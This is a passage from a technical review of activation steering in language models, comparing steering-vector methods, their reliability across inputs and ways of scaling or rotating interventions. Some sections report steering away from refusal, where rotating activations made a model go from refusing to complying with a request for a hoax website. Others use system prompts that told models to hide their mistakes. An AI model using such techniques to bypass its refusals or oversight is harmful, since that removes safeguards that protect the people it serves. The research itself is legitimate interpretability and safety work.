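| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 79.5 |
| One-box tendency | 65.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 43.1 |
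| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 55.8 |

One-box tendency refers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a reliable predictor has already filled them. Adding the mean difference gave the highest score on every behaviour, by 6 to 25 percentage points. Subtracting it also had the largest effect. Corrigibility fell to 24.3, compared with 37.1 for the classifier and 51.5 for the principal component of displacements. The principal component of activations had hardly any effect, since corrigibility was 63.9 after adding it and 63.1 after subtracting it.

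Im and Li plotted the corrigibility activations to find out why. The positive and negative examples differed along a direction almost perpendicular to the principal component of displacements, the same failure as in the small example above. The classifier's direction was similar to the mean difference, but its vector was much shorter, so the cap of 3 on the multiplier may explain most of its worse performance. A higher cap would probably not have helped the principal components, because they pointed in the wrong direction.

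The results on free text were closer. GPT-4 rated answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, and the researchers measured the difference between ratings at multipliers of +1 and −1. The mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. For corrigibility, the classifier changed the rating by 7.6 points and the mean difference by 2.3. The researchers did not tune the multipliers, so differences in vector length could again have affected the results. For refusal, the rating was already 9.6 with the mean difference subtracted, so adding it could raise the rating by at most 0.4 points, and the rating did reach 10.

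The mean difference also had a drawback that doesn't show in the averages. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the answer showing the behaviour, adding the mean-difference vector lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by as much as 53 percentage points for survival instinct. Adding the classifier's vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. The objective L starts only from negative examples, so it doesn't penalise a vector that pushes positive examples too far.

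### AxBench and the gap between detecting and steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of concepts, 500 in total, on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with vectors from two layers in each model. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 of the Gemma model's own ordinary responses to other instructions served as negative examples.

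The concepts came from a list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labeled data, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and a language model usually writes its label from examples of text that activate it. To steer with a feature, researchers add its direction to the residual stream.

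Wu and colleagues scaled the mean difference, the probe and the principal components to length 1, then tried 14 strengths for each concept. They chose the best strength on five instructions and tested it on another five. A judge model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score, also from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

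The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. All figures are averages over the two models, except those for full fine-tuning, which cover only Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
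| LoReFT (trained edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small trained addition to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (steering vector trained on outputs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component of activations | 0.652 | 0.105 |
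| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference and the linear probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. This is strong evidence that a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept but poor for steering. The result also answers part of the objection to Im and Li's test, because here both vectors had length 1 and were tested at a wide range of strengths.

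In AxBench, the principal component of differences did poorly even without the fault described earlier. Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, so a difference could run from negative to positive or the reverse. The average difference was therefore close to zero, and subtracting it could not remove the concept. The weaker methods rank differently across studies. The probe did worse than both principal components in AxBench, but Im and Li's classifier beat both on five of the seven behaviours.

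The mean difference does less well against ReFT-r1, which also adds one vector per concept to the residual stream. The researchers train this vector both to make the positive responses more probable and to detect the concept. It scored 0.543, more than double the 0.239 for the mean difference, so the vector that minimises distance between activations is not the best single vector for changing the output. However, a simpler version trained only to make the positive responses more probable scored 0.026, so training on outputs does not guarantee a better vector.

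None of the steering vectors matched prompting, and the gap was wider in the larger model. Prompting scored about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while the mean difference scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Prompting has an advantage because these models were trained extensively to follow instructions. The results still give little reason to steer for a concept that a user can simply ask for.

### The 2026 reply on sparse autoencoders

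Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels partly explained the low score of sparse autoencoders. Steering with a mislabelled feature produces the wrong concept, however well the method works. But when they instead chose features by how well each one detected the concept in the training examples, the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with the topic tags that Stack Exchange users give their questions, such as "baseball". They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 forums and matched each tag to features that were active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. They discarded rare tags and any features with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as the LoRA results in AxBench, which were close to 0.6 for this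 model. Prompting still scored higher.

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the score.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | Automatic feature labels | Tags written by forum users |
| Features tested | Sample of 500 labelled features | Best matches between tags and features |
| Operation | Adds the feature's direction | Sets the feature's activation to a fixed value |
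| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

Jørgensen and Hansen's tuning differed from AxBench's in that they had more responses to choose from. They also say it differed because they tuned the strength separately for each feature, while AxBench used one value for all features. However, Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength in AxBench separately for each concept.

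The labels and the selection of features probably explain most of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 randomly chosen features with the original automatic labels, the scores were close to those in AxBench. Features chosen by their procedure steered better than random ones even with the original labels. Using autoencoders with fewer active features made little difference.

AxBench starts from a given list of concepts, as a user with a particular behaviour in mind would. Jørgensen and Hansen start from the features and keep the concepts that match them best, so their scores don't show how well the method would work for a concept that no feature matches well. Their tags may also be easier targets, since prompting scored higher on them too. They reply that easier concepts alone would not explain why the gap between steering and prompting almost disappeared on the part of the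 score that measures whether the concept is present.

A high score does not always mean a useful answer. With an "alcohol" feature active, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly, and this answer scored 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the available autoencoders.

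They claim in their title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and their best scores are well above the 0.322 and 0.158 that the mean difference scored on Gemma-2-9B in AxBench. But they took those figures from the earlier study and did not compute mean-difference vectors for the forum tags. Prompting also scored higher with the new concepts, so the mean difference might have too.

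## How consistently one direction works across inputs

The comparisons so far rank steering vectors by their average effect, which can be positive even when a vector has the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. For example, if steering raises the score for a behaviour by 3 points on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 point on the other half, the average still rises by 1 point.

Let m(h) be the model's score for the behaviour when the residual stream is h. For a small shift along v, the score changes by approximately

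m(h + αv) − m(h) ≈ α g(h) · v

where g(h) is the gradient of the score at h. Additive steering uses the same v for every input, but g(h) can differ between inputs because the later layers are nonlinear. With a positive coefficient, steering helps where g(h) · v is positive and backfires where it is negative. Belrose's argument for the mean difference avoids this problem because it assumes a linear score. The gradient would then be β for every input, and every input would gain exactly αβ · v.

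### Steerability and anti-steerable inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made the first systematic study of how a steering vector's effect varies between inputs. They used two-option questions and compared the answers' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. They recorded this difference at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results, whose slope is the steerability. A steerability of 0.8 means that raising the coefficient by 1 raises the logit difference by about 0.8. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because adding the vector makes the intended answer less likely.

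Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, most of them sets of 1,000 questions that a language model had written to test for one personality trait, opinion or risky behaviour. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21, using difference-of-means vectors. Every dataset contained some anti-steerable inputs, and in several they made up almost half. For one type of corrigibility, the median steerability was high and most inputs were close to it. For myopic reward, the inputs formed two separate clusters.

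Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although the researchers had balanced the answer letters, the corrigibility vector worked better when the intended answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. Balancing keeps the vector from encoding the letters, but it cannot ensure that the model responds equally to the vector whichever letter is intended. Many vectors also worked better when the intended answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". These format effects explained much of the variance between inputs on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

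Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order in both models). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. They also applied vectors from ordinary prompts to prompts with an added instruction, such as one telling the model that humans were watching it. The order of datasets by steerability stayed much the same, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but steering was weaker on average. Steering tended to transfer less well when the instruction had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, although this relationship was weak.

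According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), testing at one fixed layer can make a single direction look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists. Tan and colleagues had partly checked for this by repeating the layer search on their worst datasets, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Other coefficient ranges gave much the same pattern.

Later results for some of the same behaviours are better. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) chose the layer and coefficient separately for each behaviour and allowed coefficients up to 10. At the best layer, steering raised the share of myopic answers in Gemma-2-9B from 24% to 98% of 50 test questions, so at least 37 questions switched to the myopic answer. The same procedure raised sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B only from 86% to 88%. Because the models, layers and coefficients all differ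 from those in the 2024 study, the improvement on myopic reward can't be attributed to any one of them.

### How often steering backfires

In their comparison of seven prompt formats, described earlier, Braun and colleagues also measured how often steering backfires. They added each vector to Llama 2 7B Chat with a coefficient of 1 and counted the test questions on which the logit difference fell. Across all 36 datasets, it fell on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the format. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

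The averages hide a large gap between behaviours that are easy to steer and those that are difficult. On the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the logit difference by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, but lowered it for 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions. On the six least steerable, steering lowered it for about half of the questions, and in some formats it lowered the average too. A vector with no systematic effect would also lower the logit difference for about half of the inputs, by small random amounts, so a share near 50% suggests a useless vector more than a reversed one. This share also counts a tiny fall in the logit difference the same as a large one.

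*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends these experiments, compares vectors from the different formats across datasets and across individual questions. The vectors largely succeeded and failed on the same datasets, often with correlations above 0.8. Correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. A question on which one vector backfires may therefore respond well to another vector for the same behaviour, which counts against the idea that certain questions are hard to steer with any vector.

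### How closely the displacements agree

The training data give some warning of which behaviours will be difficult. If v is the average of the displacements d₁, …, dₙ, their agreement is the average cosine between each displacement and v:

agreement = (1/n) × [cos(d₁, v) + … + cos(dₙ, v)]

In the worked example for building a vector, the original pairing gave a displacement of (2, 0) three times, so the agreement is 1. The second pairing gave (3, −1), (0, 2) and (3, −1). Their cosines with the same mean difference are 0.95, 0 and 0.95, which average to an agreement of 0.63. Braun points out that the agreement, unlike the vector, depends on how the examples are paired, so it is informative only if the two texts in each pair are closely matched.

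Among the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Low agreement also shortens the steering vector, because displacements that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Individual displacements were on average about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long on the least steerable.

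This complicates the link with effect size, since a shorter vector changes the activations less at a coefficient of 1. The share of anti-steerable inputs is better evidence because, by the approximation above, lengthening a vector doesn't change whether its effect on an input is positive or negative.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the relationship on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 multiple-choice datasets. Agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall, at 0.69 to 0.82. It divides the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes:

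‖v‖² / (total variance of the positives + total variance of the negatives)

The correlations remained when the researchers controlled for layer and when they controlled for dataset. Since the ratio contains the vector's length, part of its success could again come from magnitude. On the personality datasets, however, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone.

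### How well the classes separate along the vector

Braun and colleagues also measured how much the positive and negative activations overlap along the steering direction. They draw a line through the two class means and record each activation's position on it. With μ as the midpoint between the means, the position of an activation h is

κ = 2(h − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

so the negative mean lies at −1 and the positive mean at +1. The discriminability index is the gap between the average positions of the two classes, divided by their typical spread:

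d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √(½[var(κ₊) + var(κ₋)])

On this scale the gap is always 2, so d′ depends only on the spread. If both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, 16% of each class lies on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ is 2, and 0.6% when d′ is 5. In the worked example d′ is about 2.4 regardless of how the examples are paired, because the formula uses the two classes and not the displacements.

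Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer anti-steerable inputs. On the difficult datasets, the classes overlapped along the mean difference, but Braun found that a logistic probe could still separate them. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour, because Braun tested the probe on the same 1,000 activations used to train it. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, even with random labels.

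Predicting the outcome for one input is harder than predicting it for a dataset. To make each prediction, Hundia and colleagues generated an answer with steering, ran the unsteered model on that text and checked whether the answer's activation had a positive κ. They scored the predictions with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was 0.92 to 1.00 for myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination, where d′ was roughly 5 to 10. It was −0.07 to 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, where d′ was between 1.7 and 2.5. In free text, the results varied widely between behaviours and models, although d′ helped to choose a layer. The method needs the finished answer, so it can detect a failure only after the model has generated the text.

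An input's activation before steering can explain some failures. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, grouped the prompts on which steering did not make the target token the model's top prediction. In the most common group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the activation had a negative component along the steering vector. Billa interprets this to mean that the model did not encode the concept for those prompts. Steering may instead have moved some of these activations in the right direction but not far enough, which is a reason to try strengths that adapt to the input.

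### What more data can and cannot fix

Estimating a vector from too few pairs could make it unreliable. Braun tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat by computing a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of the 36 datasets and comparing it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawn 25 times for each size. For most datasets, the average cosine with the reference was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. These figures slightly overstate the convergence, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Vectors for the more steerable datasets needed fewer pairs to converge.

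A short calculation shows why. Let r be the typical length of a displacement divided by the length of the true mean difference. If all displacements are equally long, the agreement is exactly 1/r. The average of n independent pairs has a sampling error whose mean squared length is (r² − 1)‖v‖²/n. When this error is spread over many dimensions, it is almost at right angles to v, so the cosine between the estimated and true vectors is about

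1 / √(1 + (r² − 1)/n)

The table uses values of r close to those that Braun found for easy and difficult datasets.

| r | Agreement | Cosine with 10 pairs | With 100 pairs | With 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

More pairs bring the cosine close to 1 in both rows, but the agreement stays at 0.50 or 0.25. The main experiments used 250 pairs per vector, so sampling error can explain little of the backfiring.

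With instruction prompts too, a stable vector may not steer reliably. When Braun used instructions to create the contrast and left out the answer, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets. The displacements also agreed more closely, but these vectors did not clearly steer better than the others. All the positive prompts for a behaviour share an instruction, and its wording probably adds a common component to every displacement. Agreement within one format can therefore help to rank behaviours, but changing the format to raise it may not improve steering.

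More data doesn't help if the behaviour requires different shifts on different inputs. Suppose half of the displacements are (3, 0) and half are (−1, 0), and each input's gradient equals its own displacement. The mean difference is (1, 0), and more pairs would only make that estimate more precise. Adding (1, 0) raises the score by 3 on the first half and lowers it by 1 on the second, as in the opening example.

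Braun considers this kind of mismatch the main cause of unreliable steering. Displacement lengths varied by similar proportions in easy and difficult datasets, so the datasets differed mainly in the directions of their displacements. Bhattarai and Alhanai instead favour the explanation that steering fails when the mean difference misses the true direction. In artificial activations built around a single known direction, their signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. Because the experiment assumed a single true direction, it could not test whether real behaviours have one. They also caution that an unknown third factor could produce the correlations in real models.

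A stable vector can also be wrong because the examples contain a confound, such as topic. Better-matched pairs could fix that, but a behaviour with no common direction needs a different intervention. Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately, and propose looking for ways to split these datasets. Each part could then have its own vector.

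## Ways to express and apply the size of an intervention

After choosing a direction, the user chooses how far to move the activations along it. Most papers give this as a coefficient, which is hard to reuse in another experiment because a value that barely changes one model's output can make another model's output unreadable.

### What the coefficient leaves out

As the three-entry example showed, a coefficient's effect depends on the lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream. A short calculation shows why the stream tends to grow with depth. If h is the stream and a is the update,

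‖h + a‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h · a + ‖a‖²

When the update is at right angles to h, the middle term is zero and the sum is still longer than h. The stream gets shorter only if the update points far enough against it for the negative middle term to outweigh the last term. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that layers would have to oppose the existing stream systematically to prevent growth.

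The 2023 post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports the growth of 4.5 per cent a layer in GPT-2-XL mentioned earlier, and suggests a reason for it. Before each attention mechanism and each small network, the model copies the stream and normalises the copy, or rescales it to a standard size. This makes it hard for a layer to cancel old content but easy to overshadow it by writing new content that is 4.5 per cent larger.

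The stream grows at different rates in other models. Across the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covers, it became 4.3 times as long in GPT-2 small, 4.4 times in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 times in Gemma-2-2B. Over those layers, a vector of fixed magnitude would therefore lose about three quarters of its size relative to the stream in the first two models, but a third in Gemma.

Activations at the same layer can also differ in length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that length varies little within a layer in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found the same for Llama and Qwen but not for Gemma. Three quarters of the way through each model, the standard deviation of the length at the last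 prompt token was 6 to 9% of the mean in six Llama and Qwen models, and 53% in Gemma-2-9B.

### Conventions for the coefficient

The simplest convention is to add αv, where α is a coefficient and v is the unscaled difference between the two classes' mean activations. Setting α = 1 shifts an activation by the distance between the two means. This distance differs between behaviours, so the same α can produce shifts of different sizes.

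When u is a unit vector, adding αu shifts the activation by a distance equal to the coefficient α. The same coefficient therefore produces shifts of the same size in any direction at a given layer, but it doesn't carry over to other layers or models. Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of strengths for Gemma-2-9B than for their other models.

Inference-Time Intervention (Li et al.) adds ασu, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction u. This adjusts for how much the activations normally vary along u. However, σ depends on the texts used to measure it and on what counts as one activation. For example, activations averaged over whole responses vary less than those of single tokens, so they give a smaller σ and a weaker intervention for the same α.

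A fourth convention rescales all the vectors in a set to their average length m at that layer, then adds αmu. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses it to make coefficients comparable between behaviours. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) object in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* that each trait's strength then depends on which other traits are in the set, a problem they trace to Panickssery and colleagues' Contrastive Activation Addition. For example, if two vectors have lengths 2 and 4, m is 3, and a coefficient of 1 shifts the activations by 3 units along the first trait's vector. Adding a third vector of length 9 to the set raises m to 5, so the same coefficient shifts them by 5 units.

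Ogasawara and colleagues instead find the range of coefficients over which each vector steers effectively, and relabel its ends as −1 and 1. For a trait called "power", the range was about −0.6 to 0.5 in units of the raw vector. This keeps the traits independent, but the user has to run a steering experiment for each trait to set its scale.

The relative strength introduced earlier is, as a formula,

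η = magnitude / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered stream at that layer. If the vector is at right angles to an activation of length r, adding it turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is η, which is 11 degrees for η = 0.2 and 45 degrees for η = 1. *How Far Can You Steer?* still sets the intervention with α but reports η alongside it.

The average length r can be misleading if it includes the start of the prompt. In the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva studied, the first token can have a far longer activation than the rest. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the first has an activation of length 5,000 while the others have activations of length 100. The average is 149, so a shift of magnitude 30 has an η of 0.20, although the shift is 0.30 times the activation length for every token except the first. Relative strength also does not account for how strongly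 the later layers respond to a direction, so two vectors with the same η may have very different effects.

The table shows the same intervention in each convention. The example uses a raw vector of length 6, a standard deviation of 2 along the direction, an average length of 4 across the set of vectors, and a residual stream of length 60. The magnitude is 12 in every row.

| Convention | Added vector | Number reported |
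|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | αv | α = 2 |
| Unit vector | αu | α = 12 |
| Standard deviations | ασu | α = 6 |
| Common length | αmu | α = 3 |
| Relative strength | ηru | η = 0.2 |

At a later layer where the stream has length 150, the same magnitude of 12 gives an η of 0.08. Restoring η to 0.2 takes a magnitude of 30. The coefficient therefore rises from 12 to 30 in the unit-vector convention, but stays at 2 in the raw convention if the mean difference has also grown by a factor of 2.5.

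### Adding, setting and rotating

All of these conventions describe additive steering, in which every activation gets the same shift. Coordinate setting instead moves each activation to a chosen position t along the direction:

h ← h + (t − u · h)u

A third operation turns the activation toward u until the two have a chosen cosine γ, keeping its length fixed:

h ← ‖h‖(γu + √(1 − γ²) w)

Here w is the unit vector along the part of h that is at right angles to u.

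Suppose u = (1, 0) and we have two activations, A = (0, 5) and B = (6, 8), with lengths 5 and 10. The table shows the result of applying each operation once and twice.

| Operation | A, once | B, once | A, twice | B, twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4u | (4, 5) | (10, 8) | (8, 5) | (14, 8) |
| Set the position to 4 | (4, 5) | (4, 8) | (4, 5) | (4, 8) |
| Rotate to a cosine of 0.8 | (4, 3) | (8, 6) | (4, 3) | (8, 6) |

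All three operations bring A's component along u to 4, but they treat B differently. Addition increases B's component, which was already above 4, while setting reduces it to 4. Rotation brings it to 8, because B is twice as long as A and needs twice the component to have the same cosine with u. Rotation also reduces the second entry, which the other two operations leave unchanged.

Setting the position to t a second time has no effect, because u · h already equals t and the shift is zero. Repeating a rotation to a chosen cosine also changes nothing, but repeating a rotation by a fixed angle turns the activation again. The first rotation turned A by 53 degrees, and another 53 degrees would carry it past u to (4.8, −1.4).

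The difference between adding a vector and setting the position along u matters most when a user steers at several layers. The residual stream carries every earlier addition forward, so adding 4u at each of five layers adds a total of 20u by the last one. Setting the position at each layer only corrects for changes made by the layers in between.

Ogasawara and colleagues call coordinate setting "parameterized steering". They place the target at

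t = u · [½(1 + α)μ₊ + ½(1 − α)μ₋]

so a coefficient of 1 sends every activation to the position of the positive mean, and −1 sends it to that of the negative mean. With addition, a coefficient of 1 would carry an activation at the positive mean past it by the full distance between the two means. One trap is that a coefficient of 0 no longer means "no steering", since it sends every activation to the midpoint. On several behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, setting and adding steered about equally well, so the advantage in those tests was a more interpretable scale rather than a stronger effect.

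### A fixed coefficient against two adaptive shifts

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested whether adapting the shift to each activation reduces the damage. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to conceal their mistakes or be dismissive toward distressed users, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

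Their baseline adds the same vector to every activation. The other two methods first compare the activation's position along the direction, ρ = u · h, with the decision boundary b of a logistic probe. If ρ is at or above b, they leave the activation alone. Below b, Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves it to a fixed target,

p₊ + ασ₊

where p₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive examples' positions. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) instead adds

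2α(b − ρ)

to the position. With α = 1, this reflects the activation to the other side of the boundary, and larger values carry it further.

StTP gives a large push to an activation barely on the wrong side of the boundary, while StMP gives it almost none. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and two activations lie at −0.1 and −5. StTP with a target of 20 moves both to 20, shifting them by 20.1 and 25 units. StMP with α = 3 shifts them by 0.6 and 30 units.

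The StTP experiments used targets 24 or 36 standard deviations above the positive mean. These targets are less extreme than they look, because Herbster and colleagues computed the standard deviations from response averages but applied the shifts to single tokens, which vary more.

The table gives the results for Llama when the researchers steered every token, including the prompt. A judge model scored the trait and coherence from 0 to 100. MMLU accuracy without steering was 82.2%.

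| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Harmful prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

The coherence scores are close together partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence under the good prompt, then chose the one with the highest trait score. This ruled out the worst text for every method. The damage is clearer on MMLU, where steering with the fixed coefficient lowered the score by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion.

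With honesty steering, StTP scored even lower on MMLU than the fixed coefficient. In Llama, activations on neutral text such as exam questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP moved many of them to a distant target. StMP lost only about 3 points, which is consistent with how little it moves activations near the boundary in the example above.

StMP also restored less honesty. On Qwen, the honesty scores were 80 for the fixed coefficient, 66 for StTP and 54 for StMP, with coherence between 92 and 93 for all three. Herbster and colleagues say the adaptive methods recover traits comparably to uniform steering, which is fair for compassion but not for honesty on Qwen.

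The case against the fixed coefficient was stronger in longer conversations. With it, Llama became less coherent over ten turns with a distressed user, and the share of repeated short phrases within a response rose from about 4% to 18%. Repetition rose less with StTP and stayed stable with StMP. High fixed coefficients also lengthened Llama's compassionate responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

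Unlike the baseline, both adaptive methods skip some activations and vary the shift for the rest. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes because it has no version that adds a fixed vector only to activations below the boundary.

### Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, replace the coefficient with an angle. They rotate activations within one fixed plane, whose first axis b₁ is a difference-of-means direction, in their main experiments the one between harmful and harmless instructions. The second axis b₂ comes from the first principal component of the directions found at different layers, after removing its component along b₁. If p is the part of the activation that lies in this plane, the operation is

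h ← h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

At θ = 0°, the part of the activation in the plane points along b₁, and at θ = 180° it points the opposite way. Everything outside the plane stays the same.

Rotation has no magnitude to scale, so the same angle can work at every layer. Vu and Nguyen apply it throughout the model, to the normalised copies of the activations that the attention mechanisms and small networks take as input. The user still has to choose the angle, much as other methods need a tuned coefficient. Rotation also limits the size of the shift. If an activation has length 60 but only a part of length 6 lies in the plane of rotation, no angle can make its component along b₁ larger than 6.

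Vu and Nguyen tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. As they increased the rotation angle through a full circle, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to create a hoax website at 20 degrees and complied at 200. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on five of the six models.

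Keeping the activation's length fixed did not always keep the text coherent. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, the 7B to 14B models remained coherent at all angles, but the two 3B models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁, kept perplexity closer to normal. Even so, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on unrelated benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to other features that share the plane, and preserving length cannot solve that problem.

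### Whether to keep the length fixed

Vu and Nguyen argue for preserving an activation's length mainly because normalisation removes it anyway. The usual form divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a trained constant, so the activations (4, 5) and (8, 10) have the same normalised copy. The argument for keeping the length is strongest when a user steers that copy, as in Angular Steering, because no later step corrects its length before the next computation. *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that Angular Steering as implemented does not preserve length, and that this makes it steer worse.

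Aparin and Gaintseva tested the assumption that activations encode concepts in their direction rather than their length. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, covering truthfulness, toxicity and two kinds of sentiment data. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear probe on the original activations, another on activations scaled to length 1, and a third on the lengths alone. The first two probes' accuracies never differed by more than 1 percentage point. On movie-review sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, they were 92.5% and 92.4%, compared with 53.4% for the probe on length. Across all models and datasets, the length probe's accuracy was 45 to 58%, close to chance.

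This is good evidence that these activations can be read without regard to their length, but the length can still affect the model. A layer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, then adds its output to the original stream. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* notes, the layer has no information about how long the stream is for a particular token, so it can match its output only to the average length. An update of length 20 at right angles to a stream of length 100 turns the stream by 11 degrees, but by only 8 degrees if steering has lengthened the stream to 140.

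To measure such effects, Aparin and Gaintseva used the mean difference to steer activations toward chosen cosines and varied only the final length. The table compares the original length with one 20% longer, averaged over models and datasets. In it, η = γ/√(1 − γ²) is the relative strength that addition would need to reach cosine γ from a right angle. Perplexity measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary encyclopaedia text and is given as a multiple of its unsteered value. The task change is in percentage points.

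| Target cosine | Equivalent η | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task change, original length | Task change, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At a cosine of 0.7, Aparin and Gaintseva report that extra length improved perplexity 1.8-fold, but perplexity was still 84 times its normal value, so the model was badly damaged with or without the extra length. At a cosine of 0.3, steering had already produced most of the available task gain and length made almost no difference, so choosing a moderate strength mattered far more than choosing a length.

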